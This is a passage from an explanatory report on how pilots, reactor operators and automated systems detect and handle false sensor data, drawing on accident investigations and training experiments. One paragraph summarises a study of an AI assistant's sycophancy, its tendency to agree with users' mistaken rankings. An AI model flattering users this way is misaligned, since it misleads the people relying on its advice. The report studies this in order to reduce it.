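A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the surface, worked throughout, and so did the ground-proximity alarm that depended on it. The Peruvian investigators said the crew should have taken both into account. But by then the crew had heard so many false warnings that they could easily dismiss a true one.

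"Check with the controller" is therefore too vague for a procedure. The groundspeeds that helped the Brisbane crew were independent of their covered probes, while the altitude given to the Aeroperú crew was a copy of the suspect reading. A useful instruction names the source and the faults that would affect it, as Barthe's article does:

| Information | Pitot probe blocked | Static port blocked |
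|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | Wrong | Wrong |
| Altitude and vertical speed | Correct | Wrong |
| Autopilot and flight director | Wrong | Wrong |
| Altitude reported by the controller | Correct | Wrong |

Even this table is simplified. On Sunwing's Boeing, the fault was in the pitot system, but the right-hand computer also used the bad pressure to correct its altitude. The transponder took its altitude from that computer, so it transmitted an altitude about 300 feet too high.

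### Nuclear procedures after 1979

Before Three Mile Island, American reactor operators had emergency procedures organised by event, such as a broken coolant pipe or a ruptured steam-generator tube. They had to identify the event before they could choose the procedure. At Three Mile Island they did not recognise that the reactor was losing coolant, so they could not choose the right procedure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to write procedures based on symptoms. In the version that Westinghouse and its customers developed, control-room staff monitor six safety functions in order of priority: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of coolant. A short decision tree for each function uses a few instrument readings to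 assign a colour. If the colour is red, operators leave their current procedure and restore that function, whatever the cause.

The rule for cutting back emergency cooling water shows how this protects against a misleading gauge. At Three Mile Island the operators cut it back because the pressuriser looked too full. Under the later procedures several conditions must hold together, and one of them is that the coolant is safely below its boiling point:

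margin = T_boil(p) − T

Here T is the coolant temperature and T_boil(p) is the temperature at which water boils at pressure p. At a normal operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals, water boils at about 345°C, so coolant at 315°C has a margin of 30 degrees. If a leak lowers the pressure to 7 megapascals, the boiling point falls to about 286°C and the coolant boils. The pressuriser can still read full at that point, but even then the operator may not reduce the flow.

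Westinghouse plants kept their event-based recovery procedures, which rely on diagnosis, and monitored safety functions alongside them. Procedures based on symptoms still depend on instruments, since a false temperature or pressure reading gives a false margin. The procedures allow for some of this by setting more cautious limits when heat or radiation inside the containment building may have affected the sensors. Plant operators have far more time than pilots, usually enough to follow a written chart, so they need to memorise less.

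### A common structure

The two industries' procedures, and the cases in which crews struggled, suggest eight parts that a procedure for suspect data should have:

| Part | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Notices a defined sign and names it aloud | The call "unreliable speed" |
| Make safe | Puts the system in a state known to be safe without the suspect data | 15° of pitch and maximum thrust; emergency water left running |
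| Isolate | Stops the suspect data from driving anything | Autopilot, automatic thrust and flight directors off |
| Cross-check | Compares the data with a source that does not share the fault | Radio altimeter against altimeter |
| Decide | Chooses a source, or concludes that none is good | Sunwing's crew relying on the left-hand instruments |
| Continue in fallback | Works by the simpler method and within its limits | Pitch-and-thrust tables |
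| Restore | Returns to normal working only after a stated test | The faulty unit identified and the others confirmed |
| Report | Records every symptom and preserves the data | A single full account for maintenance and safety staff |

Isolation at this stage means disconnecting the automation. The operator has to wait until after the cross-check to discard a sensor, for the reasons Barthe gives. Making safe and isolating may be a single action, as they nearly are in the Airbus memory items.

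Reporting is the easiest part to neglect after a safe landing. Two days before the Toronto flight, an owl had struck the aircraft's right-hand pitot tube in Mexico. Engineers cleaned the tube and returned the aircraft to service. After the Toronto flight, the captain entered only the unreliable airspeed and an overweight landing in the aircraft's log. He also told the safety department about the stick shaker, but gave the full list of symptoms only to the chief pilot. None of these accounts led Sunwing, the airline, to treat the event as serious, and the cockpit voice recording was overwritten. Six months earlier, Sunwing had received a Boeing advisory about crews' difficulty with false airspeed but had not passed it on to its pilots.

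### Where these procedures run into trouble

Operators start a procedure later when the signs are ambiguous. Sunwing's first officer saw the relevant sign at 80 knots but had a reasonable, harmless explanation for it. A procedure can reduce this problem by stating how large a difference matters and what to say on seeing it. But a stricter threshold adds a delay of its own. To filter out brief disagreements, the 737's alert required a difference of more than five knots for five continuous seconds. The aircraft was gaining about four knots every second during that take-off, so it gained about 20 knots in that time.

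One fault can also trigger several checklists. The Brisbane crew had to handle messages about the automatic thrust and the flight controls, as well as the normal after-take-off checks, which they never did. Airbus already had a rule that memory items come before everything else. But a crew can apply that rule only after someone has identified the fault, and the message on the screen was for a different one.

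Sometimes the operator has too little time to follow any procedure. ATSB describes an experiment in an A380 simulator in which an engine failed about three seconds before V₁ without triggering an alert. Five of the six crews with the captain flying stopped, but six of the seven with the captain monitoring continued. The fault was not false data and the sample was small, but the split suggests that near V₁ the outcome may depend on who is flying. Such cases need a simple rule, decided beforehand.

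A procedure can also do harm when the data are sound. Let q be the probability that the data are false, M the harm from carrying on normally if they are, and C the harm from acting if they are not. Assuming that the action prevents M, it is worth taking when:

q × M > (1 − q) × C, so q > C / (C + M)

The operator should act once the probability that the data are false exceeds 1% if relying on false data would be 99 times as harmful as responding needlessly, or 50% if the two harms are equal. Nobody can supply exact values in a cockpit, but the rule explains why different steps in the same procedure need different standards of evidence.

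Setting a safe pitch and thrust for a minute does little harm, so Barthe recommends it "in case of any doubt", but she wants crews to positively identify a faulty source before eliminating it. At Brisbane, the crew switched off all three air data units and lost the normal lowering of the landing gear, steering on the ground and automatic control of cabin pressure. The landing gear doors scraped the runway, and the aircraft had to be towed to the gate. Switching off the units was reasonable because every probe was covered, but it would not have been if only one display had been wrong.

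Rejecting a take-off becomes more dangerous as speed rises. The TSB cites a 1990 NTSB study which found that stopping from 100 knots or more carried a high potential for an accident, and that crews often did it unnecessarily or badly. A doubtful airspeed reading is a good reason to stop at 60 knots, but at 140 knots it is usually safer to continue if an engine is running normally and the crew still has one believable airspeed reading.

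## What training prepares operators for false data?

A procedure for suspect data assumes that the operator will recognise the fault, remember the first steps and carry them out under stress. Training can provide four separate things towards that, and a course that provides one may leave out the others:

| What training can give | What the operator can then do | A case in which it was missing |
|---|---|---|
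| Knowledge of dependencies | Tell which displays, alarms and automatic functions use the suspect sensor | Birgenair's captain engaged an autopilot that took its speed from his faulty side |
| Skill in the fallback | Run the system by hand without the suspect data | Air France 447's co-pilots had not trained in manual flying at high altitude |
| Practice in recognition | Spot the fault in a form that no instructor has shown them | Sunwing's first officer saw a low speed and assumed the captain had called 80 knots early |
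| Composure | Keep control in the first seconds of surprise | West Air Sweden's pilots only swore and exclaimed as their aircraft began to dive |

According to the ATSB, Airbus recommended training after the Brisbane take-off with covered probes. The subjects include how the airspeed systems work, how to cross-check them, scenarios with unreliable airspeed, and the non-technical skills that crews need. The teaching method has also made a large difference in experiments.

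### Experience without recognition

On 10 February 2025, two pilots took off from Townsville, Queensland, with covers on both pitot tubes of their Fairchild Metro, a small turboprop carrying freight. According to ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication on take-off involving Fairchild SA227, VH-UZN* (2026), the first officer expected about 80 knots, saw the reading waver between 60 and 70, and called for a stop. The captain looked at the satellite-navigation unit, which showed a groundspeed of 100 to 110 knots. The captain was unsure how much wet runway was left and continued the take-off. The first officer flew by the satellite speed until the right-hand cover disintegrated and the airspeed indicator on that side recovered. The crew landed safely.

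The ATSB concluded that the crew had not recognised a slowly rising airspeed as a symptom of blocked pitot tubes. That seems a little unfair to the first officer, who called for the right action without knowing the cause. The captain had more than 3,400 hours on the type, but pitot tubes nearly always work, so ordinary flying gives almost no practice in recognising a blocked one. An airline can't treat flying hours as a substitute for that practice. The exact sequence of events is uncertain, because the ATSB interviewed the pilots five months later and the flight recorder had overwritten its data.

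### Why an announced drill tests only part of the response

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether pilots could apply drilled responses when an emergency looked unfamiliar. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the experiment, reports that 18 working Boeing 747 pilots flew in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways.

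*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* reports that surprised pilots took longer to respond to a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. None of these emergencies involved false data, but the result is still relevant because the pilots knew the correct responses and had trouble when they had to work out for themselves which one to use.

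An instructor who announces an unreliable-airspeed exercise has already detected the fault, identified it and chosen the procedure, so the trainee only has to execute it. Let d be the chance that a crew recognises the fault and chooses the right procedure unaided, and e the chance that it then carries out the procedure properly:

chance of success in flight = d × e

An announced drill measures only how reliably crews execute the procedure once they know about the fault. Suppose crews recognise the fault 80 times in 100 and, when they do, execute the procedure correctly 99 times in 100. The drill would give a success rate of 99%, but crews in flight would succeed about 79% of the time. Announced drills still help crews learn the steps and settings, but even a perfect score doesn't measure how often they would recognise the fault themselves.

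Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested a remedy in a simulator with 20 airline pilots, split into two groups of ten. Both groups practised flying an unfamiliar twin-propeller aircraft with a failed engine or a faulty rudder. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in all. The control group knew beforehand what would fail and met each failure several times in a row. For the other group, the researchers mixed the failures, varied their timing and severity, and changed the wind. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots heard only that something would go wrong.

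Both groups then flew a circuit in which one engine lost most of its power and the rudder later became much less effective, a combination they had not practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. In the control group, only two of the ten did, and four lost control of the aircraft.

During practice, the pilots with varied training took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor comparing the two courses by performance in class might have chosen the less effective one. In the test, the groups did not clearly differ in how quickly they named the faults, but the pilots with varied training found the events easier to understand and managed thrust better. Varied training seems to have improved their understanding of the aircraft more than their speed in recognizing faults.

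The same pilots also faced a false airspeed reading that, from lift-off, fell one knot further below the true speed every second. Those who identified the problem took an average of 118 seconds after varied practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the error kept growing at that rate, the display was more than 100 knots too low by then.

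Neither group had practised airspeed faults, and the researchers included the airspeed test mainly to check that the groups were otherwise similar, so the result is not evidence against varied training. It does suggest that half an hour of practice with varied engine and rudder failures does little to help pilots recognise a false reading. An airline that wants crews to recognise false airspeed should have them practise it in several forms.

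### Startle and surprise

Startle is an immediate reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise occurs when events do not match what a person expected, so a slowly drifting gauge can surprise an operator without startling them. According to research for EASA on both effects, people may abandon well-learned procedures for "the first thing that comes to mind".

Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain and human-factors researcher, tested a short course in an experiment with 40 two-pilot airline crews (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017). About half received a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a fixed sequence of callouts: pitch to the horizon, power to 80%, wings level, then analyse the problem. The callouts resemble the memory items for unreliable airspeed.

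In one scenario, ice blocked the pitot system at cruising altitude, the automatic flight system disconnected and a stall indication appeared briefly. Evaluators scored each crew from 1 to 5, with 3 as the American standard for an airline transport pilot. Nine untrained crews averaged 2.67 and 11 trained crews averaged 3.72. The group sizes and the spread of the scores give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.7 points for the difference. The gain was similar in another scenario, where a landing-gear warning interrupted an approach with limited fuel.

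The results are encouraging for an hour's practice. But every crew eventually recovered, trained or not, so the experiment does not show that the course would prevent accidents. If the evaluators knew which crews had taken the course, they may also have scored those crews generously. In the pitot-icing scenario, identifying the problem was the most significant factor in a crew's success, so composure alone was probably not enough.

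### The Royal Flying Doctor Service PC-12

On the night of 22 June 2020, a Royal Flying Doctor Service pilot was descending through cloud towards Albany, Western Australia, in a Pilatus PC-12 with a doctor and a nurse on board. An alert showed that the airspeeds on the two main displays differed by more than ten knots. The pilot compared both with the standby instrument, judged that the left display was wrong, and told controllers that a blocked pitot tube was the likely cause.

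The pilot then climbed to get out of the cloud. The speed on the left-hand display rose until it set off a false overspeed alert, and the pilot turned back towards Jandakot. The same display fell to zero during the descent. Both errors are consistent with a blocked probe. The aircraft landed safely.

ATSB's *Unreliable Airspeed Indication involving Pilatus PC-12/47E, VH-OWI, near Albany, Western Australia* (2021) concludes that recent training helped the pilot identify the false airspeed. About a month before the flight, the pilot had taken a proficiency check and, guided by a training pilot, observed how the aircraft performed at different combinations of power and attitude. The pilot said that the check made them more confident that the tube was blocked and that the other displays were correct.

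Flight Safety Australia's *Instrument failure* describes the training given by Terry Robinson, the captain who conducted the check. He teaches pilots to first set a known power and attitude, as in the airline procedure. They then test the readings by comparing them with the performance they expect at those settings or by working out how a blocked tube or port would affect each instrument. His training therefore covers the fallback and some of the knowledge needed to recognise a fault. He also stresses that pilots can be startled and should take a few seconds to make the right decision.

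The article contrasts this flight with Air France 447 and attributes the different outcomes to how the pilots responded. The PC-12 pilot also had an easier problem, because an alert identified the airspeed mismatch and the right-hand and standby displays stayed correct. The Air France crew had no such alert and temporarily lost all three speeds. The article attributes both aircraft's false readings to ice, but the ATSB thought ice was unlikely in the PC-12 because the heating system was working. Engineers had found foreign material in the pitot tube's drain, and this material had probably let water collect inside the tube.

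The flight shows that a pilot can use the method successfully at night, in cloud and turbulence. One case cannot show what this pilot would have done without the check, or how many recently checked pilots have mishandled the same fault. The evidence that training helped is the pilot's own account, and pilots seem to credit training readily. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots said that training helped them recognise when they had lost their sense of the aircraft's attitude or motion. Measuring how much the training helps would require comparing many trained and untrained pilots.

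### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Operators of a reliable automated aid may never see it fail until a failure has serious consequences. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether training could safely expose operators to such failures beforehand. They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs.

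All the students learned to find faults by hand and received a warning that the aid could fail. During practice, half of them also saw it miss two faults out of ten. In a 100-minute test with 14 faults, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last:

| Result in the test | Warned only | Warned and saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
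| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The groups were small, and the percentages for the first missed fault represent eight of ten people and two of 11. Even so, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, apparently because one failure during the test taught the other group the same lesson. In a real plant, the first missed alarm could cause an accident, so it is better to learn from a failure in a simulator.

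The training did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. About 74% followed it, at similar rates in both groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the opposite pattern. Trainees who had seen the aid give false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. Trainees seem to learn to distrust the function they have seen fail. A course should therefore include every important kind of failure, as the Delft result on airspeed also suggests.

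*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* takes the more pessimistic view that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even in the better-trained group, about one person in five missed each undetected fault.

### Training people to check AI output

The evidence on courses for users of AI systems is newer and less direct. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied an AI assistant's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people completed analytical ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with the assistant, both before and after training in writing prompts. The training was either general or focused on the assistant's tendency to agree.

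After the training, the assistant copied fewer of the participants' mistakes, but mistakes in the conversation still affected its advice. Koyuturk and colleagues concluded that such training may not be enough to make AI support independent of the user's beliefs. The suspect input in this experiment was the user's own ranking. The training improved how people asked for advice, but a prompting course may not teach the separate skill of recognising bad advice.

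The trial in Pakistan cannot show whether its 20-hour AI course reduced the harm from ChatGPT's errors. Every physician in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken the course, so there was no untrained comparison group. To measure its effect, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups the same wrong advice.

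Medical teachers are starting to design more practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then used a custom application containing a chatbot. The paper notes that few empirical studies have examined automation bias at this stage of medical training.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, recommends simulations that deliberately include wrong advice from the AI. It also recommends that clinicians assess the patient before seeing the AI's answer, and pause when that answer conflicts with the patient's condition. Bahner's experiments support practising with wrong advice, but they tested engineering students running a simulated life-support system, so they are weak evidence for how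 clinicians would behave at a bedside.

### When training makes operators too suspicious

Showing people failures may also make them reject good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the harm, although it tested how AI advice was presented rather than training. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them.

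More detailed advice and explanations made participants more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling when it was wrong. They followed 77.4% of its correct advice, up from 67.8%, but rejected 35.4% of its wrong advice, down from 43.8%.

Even a small rise in needless overrides matters when an aid is usually right. Suppose an aid gives correct advice in 95 cases out of 100, and training raises the share of wrong advice that operators catch by 20 percentage points. Operators then catch one more error per 100 cases (0.05 × 20). If the same training makes them reject an extra two percentage points of correct advice, they wrongly override the aid in almost two more cases per 100 (0.95 × 2). The training then does more harm than good, unless following wrong advice is at least about twice as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

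Bahner's results are fairly reassuring on this point, because distrust of the alarms did not spread to the diagnoses. But trainees who had seen missed alarms checked the system about a third more often, which in a busy control room takes attention from other work. The aid also missed one fault in five during their practice, which could mislead trainees about how often a real aid fails. Trainers can reduce this risk by giving the actual failure rate and including exercises in which the system is right. In those exercises, they should mark a needless override as an error, as they would a missed fault.

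### How long does training last?

The Delft pilots and Bahner's students took their tests on the same day as their practice, when any benefit was probably near its peak. Flight Safety Foundation reports that Gillen called for research into how well his training works over longer intervals. The PC-12 pilot's check was about a month old. According to Flight Safety Australia, such checks take place twice a year, so a fault at a random time would come three months after the last check on average, and sometimes almost six. None of these experiments shows how often an employer should repeat the training.

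Automation can also erode operators' manual skills, because they rarely work by hand while the system is running well. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* calls this deskilling and recommends training that maintains manual skills as well as AI skills. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show how quickly skill declines. Operators may need separate practice in recognizing false data, because a pilot who regularly flies by hand with working instruments maintains manual skills but gets no practice in spotting a false reading.

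### What regulators require of airline crews

After the Air France 447 accident, EASA issued a 2009 bulletin recommending, but not requiring, that airlines train crews in their unreliable-airspeed procedures and regularly check crews' knowledge and proficiency. Since March 2019, US rules have required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly manually after losing reliable airspeed. European rules require airlines to train crews to prevent and recover from upsets, which are unintended extreme attitudes or speeds. The regulator's guidance on that training covers startle and surprise.

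These requirements address the fallback and composure more directly than the recognition of false data. As of 2018, regulations required standardised scenarios in the checks that qualify a pilot on an aircraft type. This made the checks fairly predictable, and the regulations allowed airlines to make the training before them just as predictable. Standard scenarios let examiners judge every pilot on the same tasks, but a pilot who knows what is coming can pass without recognising a false reading. Airlines can keep the standard check and put unannounced faults in separate training sessions, where pilots can miss one and learn from it without risking their licence.

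## When should the system reject bad data without the operator?

Procedures and training rely on a person to catch the fault. The main objection is that a surprised person is a weak last defence, so the computer should discard the bad reading before it does harm. The captain of a West Air Sweden flight followed a false display within a few seconds, too quickly for any checklist to help. But automatic rejection has also failed, and on at least one flight the computers kept two bad sensors and discarded the good one.

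### What automation leaves to the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

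People are bad at both monitoring an automatic system and taking over from it. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who is out of practice usually has to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because designers installed it to decide faster and use more information than a person can.

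Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time there is:

| Time before harm | What Bainbridge recommends |
|---|---|
| A few seconds, without warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, the plant should not be built |
| Somewhat longer | Manual responses practised so often that they "buy time", with some steps automated if there are too many |
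| Several minutes | Manual shutdown, while the operator works out what is happening |

Her example of a failure within seconds was a nuclear reactor. Some aircraft faults also belong in that first row now that computers can move an aircraft's controls against the pilot's wishes.

Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and does not measure how often operators fail. Her argument also counts somewhat against automatic rejection, because a system that rejects bad data is one more automatic device for someone to supervise. She asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working properly.

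### How three sensors vote

With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is wrong. A third sensor makes a vote possible. The simplest rule is to use the middle reading, so that one wild value has no effect.

The Airbus A321 has a different rule for angle of attack, according to the German accident investigators, BFU (2015). Three vanes on the fuselage turn with the airflow, and each sends its angle to its own air data unit. The flight control computers compare each angle with the average of all three and reject any unit whose angle is too far from it. They use only units 1 and 2 in their calculations unless they have rejected one of them.

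Suppose two vanes freeze at the same angle s, while the third correctly reads x:

average = (2s + x) / 3

distance of each frozen reading from the average = |x − s| / 3

distance of the correct reading from the average = 2|x − s| / 3

The correct reading is always twice as far from the average as the frozen ones, so it is the first to cross the threshold.

How much this weakness matters depends on how often sensors fail together. Suppose each of three sensors has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is about 3 × 0.001², or 0.000003, because there are three possible pairs. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from an event that makes all three fail at once, that event adds 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, to the probability, which is about 17 times the figure for independent failures.

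| Share of failures that strike all three | Probability that the vote fails | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000003 | 333 times |
| 1% | 0.000013 | 77 times |
| 5% | 0.000053 | 19 times |
| 10% | 0.000102 | 10 times |

The 5% is an illustration, not a measured figure for any aircraft, but with these sensors the common cause is the larger risk once its share exceeds about 0.3%. Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. With five, the probability of three failing independently is about 0.00000001, but the 0.00005 from the common cause remains. In one respect, the calculation also understates the relative risk of the common cause, because two sensors that fail independently will often give different wrong readings, which a computer can recognise as a three-way disagreement, while sensors that freeze together tend to give matching ones.

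### Two frozen vanes

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. According to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA investigation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without masking its angle-of-attack sensors properly. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze during cruise, locking both vanes at about 4 degrees. No warning appeared because the vanes had frozen at nearly the same time and angle.

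One of the crew's checks before returning the aircraft to its owner was to slow down until the automatic stall protection took over. They attempted this at about 3,000 feet, far below the altitude in Airbus's manual. The protection never acted because the measured angle of attack never rose. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were wrong too. According to BEA's findings, which Albright reproduces, the frozen vanes made these speeds fall in proportion to the airspeed as the aircraft slowed. At 99 knots the third sensor, which still worked, set off the stall warning, and the crew lost control during the recovery.

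It may not be quite right to say, as people sometimes do, that two frozen sensors outvoted a sound one. In its findings, BEA attributes the loss of protection to the matching blockages and does not mention a rejection of sensor 3. If the A320's computers worked as BFU describes for the A321, they did not need to reject sensor 3 because they were already calculating with the other two.

An automatic comparison exposed the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The results differed enough to produce a "CHECK GW" (gross weight) message, but the crew did not notice it. The comparison worked because the fuel calculation did not depend on the angle-of-attack vanes. Even a crew that saw the message would have had to work out that a weight discrepancy meant the stall protection might not work.

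An A321 with 109 people on board had nearly the same fault after leaving Bilbao on 5 November 2014, and this time the computers did reject the good sensor:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56–07:57 | Vanes 1 and 2 stop moving at 4.2° and 4.6° |
| 08:03:52 | The crew disconnects the autopilot, and the computers push the nose down |
| 08:04:54 | The computers reject unit 3, whose vane is working |
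| 08:36 | The crew switches off unit 3, sees no change and turns it back on |
| 08:52 | Technicians on the ground suggest that vanes 1 and 2 may be frozen |
| 08:59 | The crew switches off unit 2, and the nose-down command stops |

The frozen readings had disabled the protection at Perpignan, but here they activated it. The protection acts at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster. During the climb, that threshold fell to 4.2 degrees while the measured angle stayed at about 4.5, so the computers treated a normal climb as an approaching stall. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute until the commander pulled his sidestick fully back. He then had to keep it more than halfway back to hold altitude.

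The crew used their pitch and thrust tables to confirm that the airspeed was correct, but found no procedure for the fault they had. With help from the ground, they stopped the nose-down command after about 55 minutes by switching off unit 2. This worked because the computers had already rejected unit 3, and with two units gone, they changed to a simpler control mode without the protection that was commanding the nose down.

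A month later Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units in such a case, and warned that even full back stick might not stop the descent. European regulators made the procedure compulsory the next day. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation replaced this emergency procedure with a requirement to inspect and replace certain sensors. An earlier American rule on blocked vanes had also required a crew procedure. Changing the sensor plates was an optional way to end that requirement. The regulators seem to have regarded the procedures as protection until someone fixed the hardware.

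### Gazpromavia 9608

Maintenance, like ice, can make sensors agree on a wrong value. On 12 July 2024, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 of the Russian airline Gazpromavia crashed near Kolomna six minutes after leaving a maintenance centre, killing the three crew members. Aviation Week's *Gazpromavia Superjet Crash Caused By Malfunctioning AOA Sensor* reports that workers there had replaced two of its four angle-of-attack sensors. Those two supplied the captain's and first officer's displays, and the other two supplied a reserve computer.

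The Moscow-based Interstate Aviation Committee completed its investigation in July 2025. AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024* gives its conclusions in English. The Committee found that workers had mixed up the left and right mounting plates, so both main air data systems read too high. The aircraft's "consolidated" angle of attack reached the limit at which the stall protection acts, and the computers lowered the nose. The conclusions do not cover how the computers combine the readings, but a vote between two high readings and one correct one would have had the same result.

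The system detected the disagreement between sources, and alerts about the air data and airspeed appeared and cleared about 20 times as the difference moved above and below a threshold. FlightGlobal reports that the pilots compared their two main displays, found speeds of 180 and 190 knots, and continued. That was a reasonable check, but it compared two systems that workers had disturbed in the same way and left out the reserve system.

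When the nose went down, the pilots briefly stopped the descent, but the aircraft then exceeded its speed limit. A second protection deployed the spoilers to slow it, which also reduced lift. With both protections active, the captain could not raise the nose, even though he held his sidestick fully back for the last 28 seconds. The investigators noted that the crew had no procedure for this situation.

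A computer could have found the error from data already on board. In level flight, angle of attack roughly equals pitch. The aircraft was flying level with its nose up 5 to 6 degrees, but the two main systems gave angles of attack between 10 and 13.5 degrees. Pitch comes from inertial sensors, so a mistake in fitting the vanes does not affect it. Few pilots would make this comparison during a confusing departure, but a computer can make it continuously.

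Another Gazpromavia Superjet had angle-of-attack errors after work at the same centre in May 2024. Its crew switched the captain's instruments to the reserve computer and landed safely. The fault may have been easier to handle. AeroInside, describing what appears to be the same flight, reports that one reading jumped to 7.2 degrees while the other two stayed near zero.

After the accident, the manufacturer urged operators not to let one mechanic replace more than one angle-of-attack sensor on the same aircraft. This reduces the share of failures that affect several sensors at once. According to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024), the manufacturer also added crew guidance to the flight manual.

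### Qantas 72

A system with three sources can also fail when only one is bad. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The unit was probably labeling one measurement's value as another's. It marked the false air data as valid, so other systems had no direct indication that anything was wrong.

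ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains why the flight control computers did not filter out all the spikes. The computers normally averaged the first two of the three angle-of-attack readings. If either differed greatly from the other two, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike well, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could enter the calculation just as the stored value expired.

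Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The autopilot had already disconnected, and the crew had already received false stall and overspeed warnings. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* describes the captain switching to the second autopilot while the faulty unit continued to send bad data. The ATSB considered the crew's response timely and appropriate.

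ATSB knew of only one failure of the filter in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, although a rate based on one event is very uncertain. Certification rules allowed this rate because ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous"; a catastrophic effect would have had to be at least 36 times rarer. Peer reviews, safety analysis and simulations during development had all missed the weakness.

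Airbus redesigned the calculation so that bad data from any one unit would not affect it, according to ATSB (2011). This is a strong argument for fixing the design, because the fix protects every aircraft with the new software and does not depend on a pilot's memory. But the fix covers only a single bad unit, and after the A321 incident in 2014, Airbus had to send A330 and A340 crews a similar warning about vanes that freeze together.

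### Turning off a function or finding another source

Boeing's redesign of the 737 MAX shows how software can reject bad data with too few sensors for a majority vote. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side (Fear of Landing, *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, 2023). In the two accidents, MCAS used data from only one. The revised software compares both and keeps MCAS off when they disagree. The software can't tell which sensor is right, but it doesn't need to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The comparison would miss an error shared by both sensors, and turning MCAS off does not by itself stop a false stall warning caused by the bad sensor.

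Airspeed is harder to do without, so Airbus has taken a different approach. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* describes a function that identifies the faulty source and removes its readings from the pilots' displays. If every pitot tube gives wrong values, the aircraft calculates a backup airspeed from other sensors. The engines can also supply data for an airspeed estimate, and they are less sensitive to debris than pitot tubes.

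The function takes over the cross-checking and choice of source, which the Brisbane crew did not finish until well into their climb. The backup is probably its most valuable part, because ice or covers on the probes would not affect it in the same way. But Airbus gives no figures for how often the function chooses correctly, and its account is partly promotional. Barthe warns that the units that agree may be the faulty ones, which applies equally to computers and pilots.

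Automatic rejection is easiest to justify when harm would come before a person could respond and a mistaken rejection would do little harm. The MCAS comparison meets both conditions. When the aircraft needs the measurement to fly safely, the computer should have evidence besides agreement between similar sensors before it discards a reading. If it has none, it is safer for the computer to limit what the suspect data can control and tell the crew that the sources disagree.

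### What the operator still has to know

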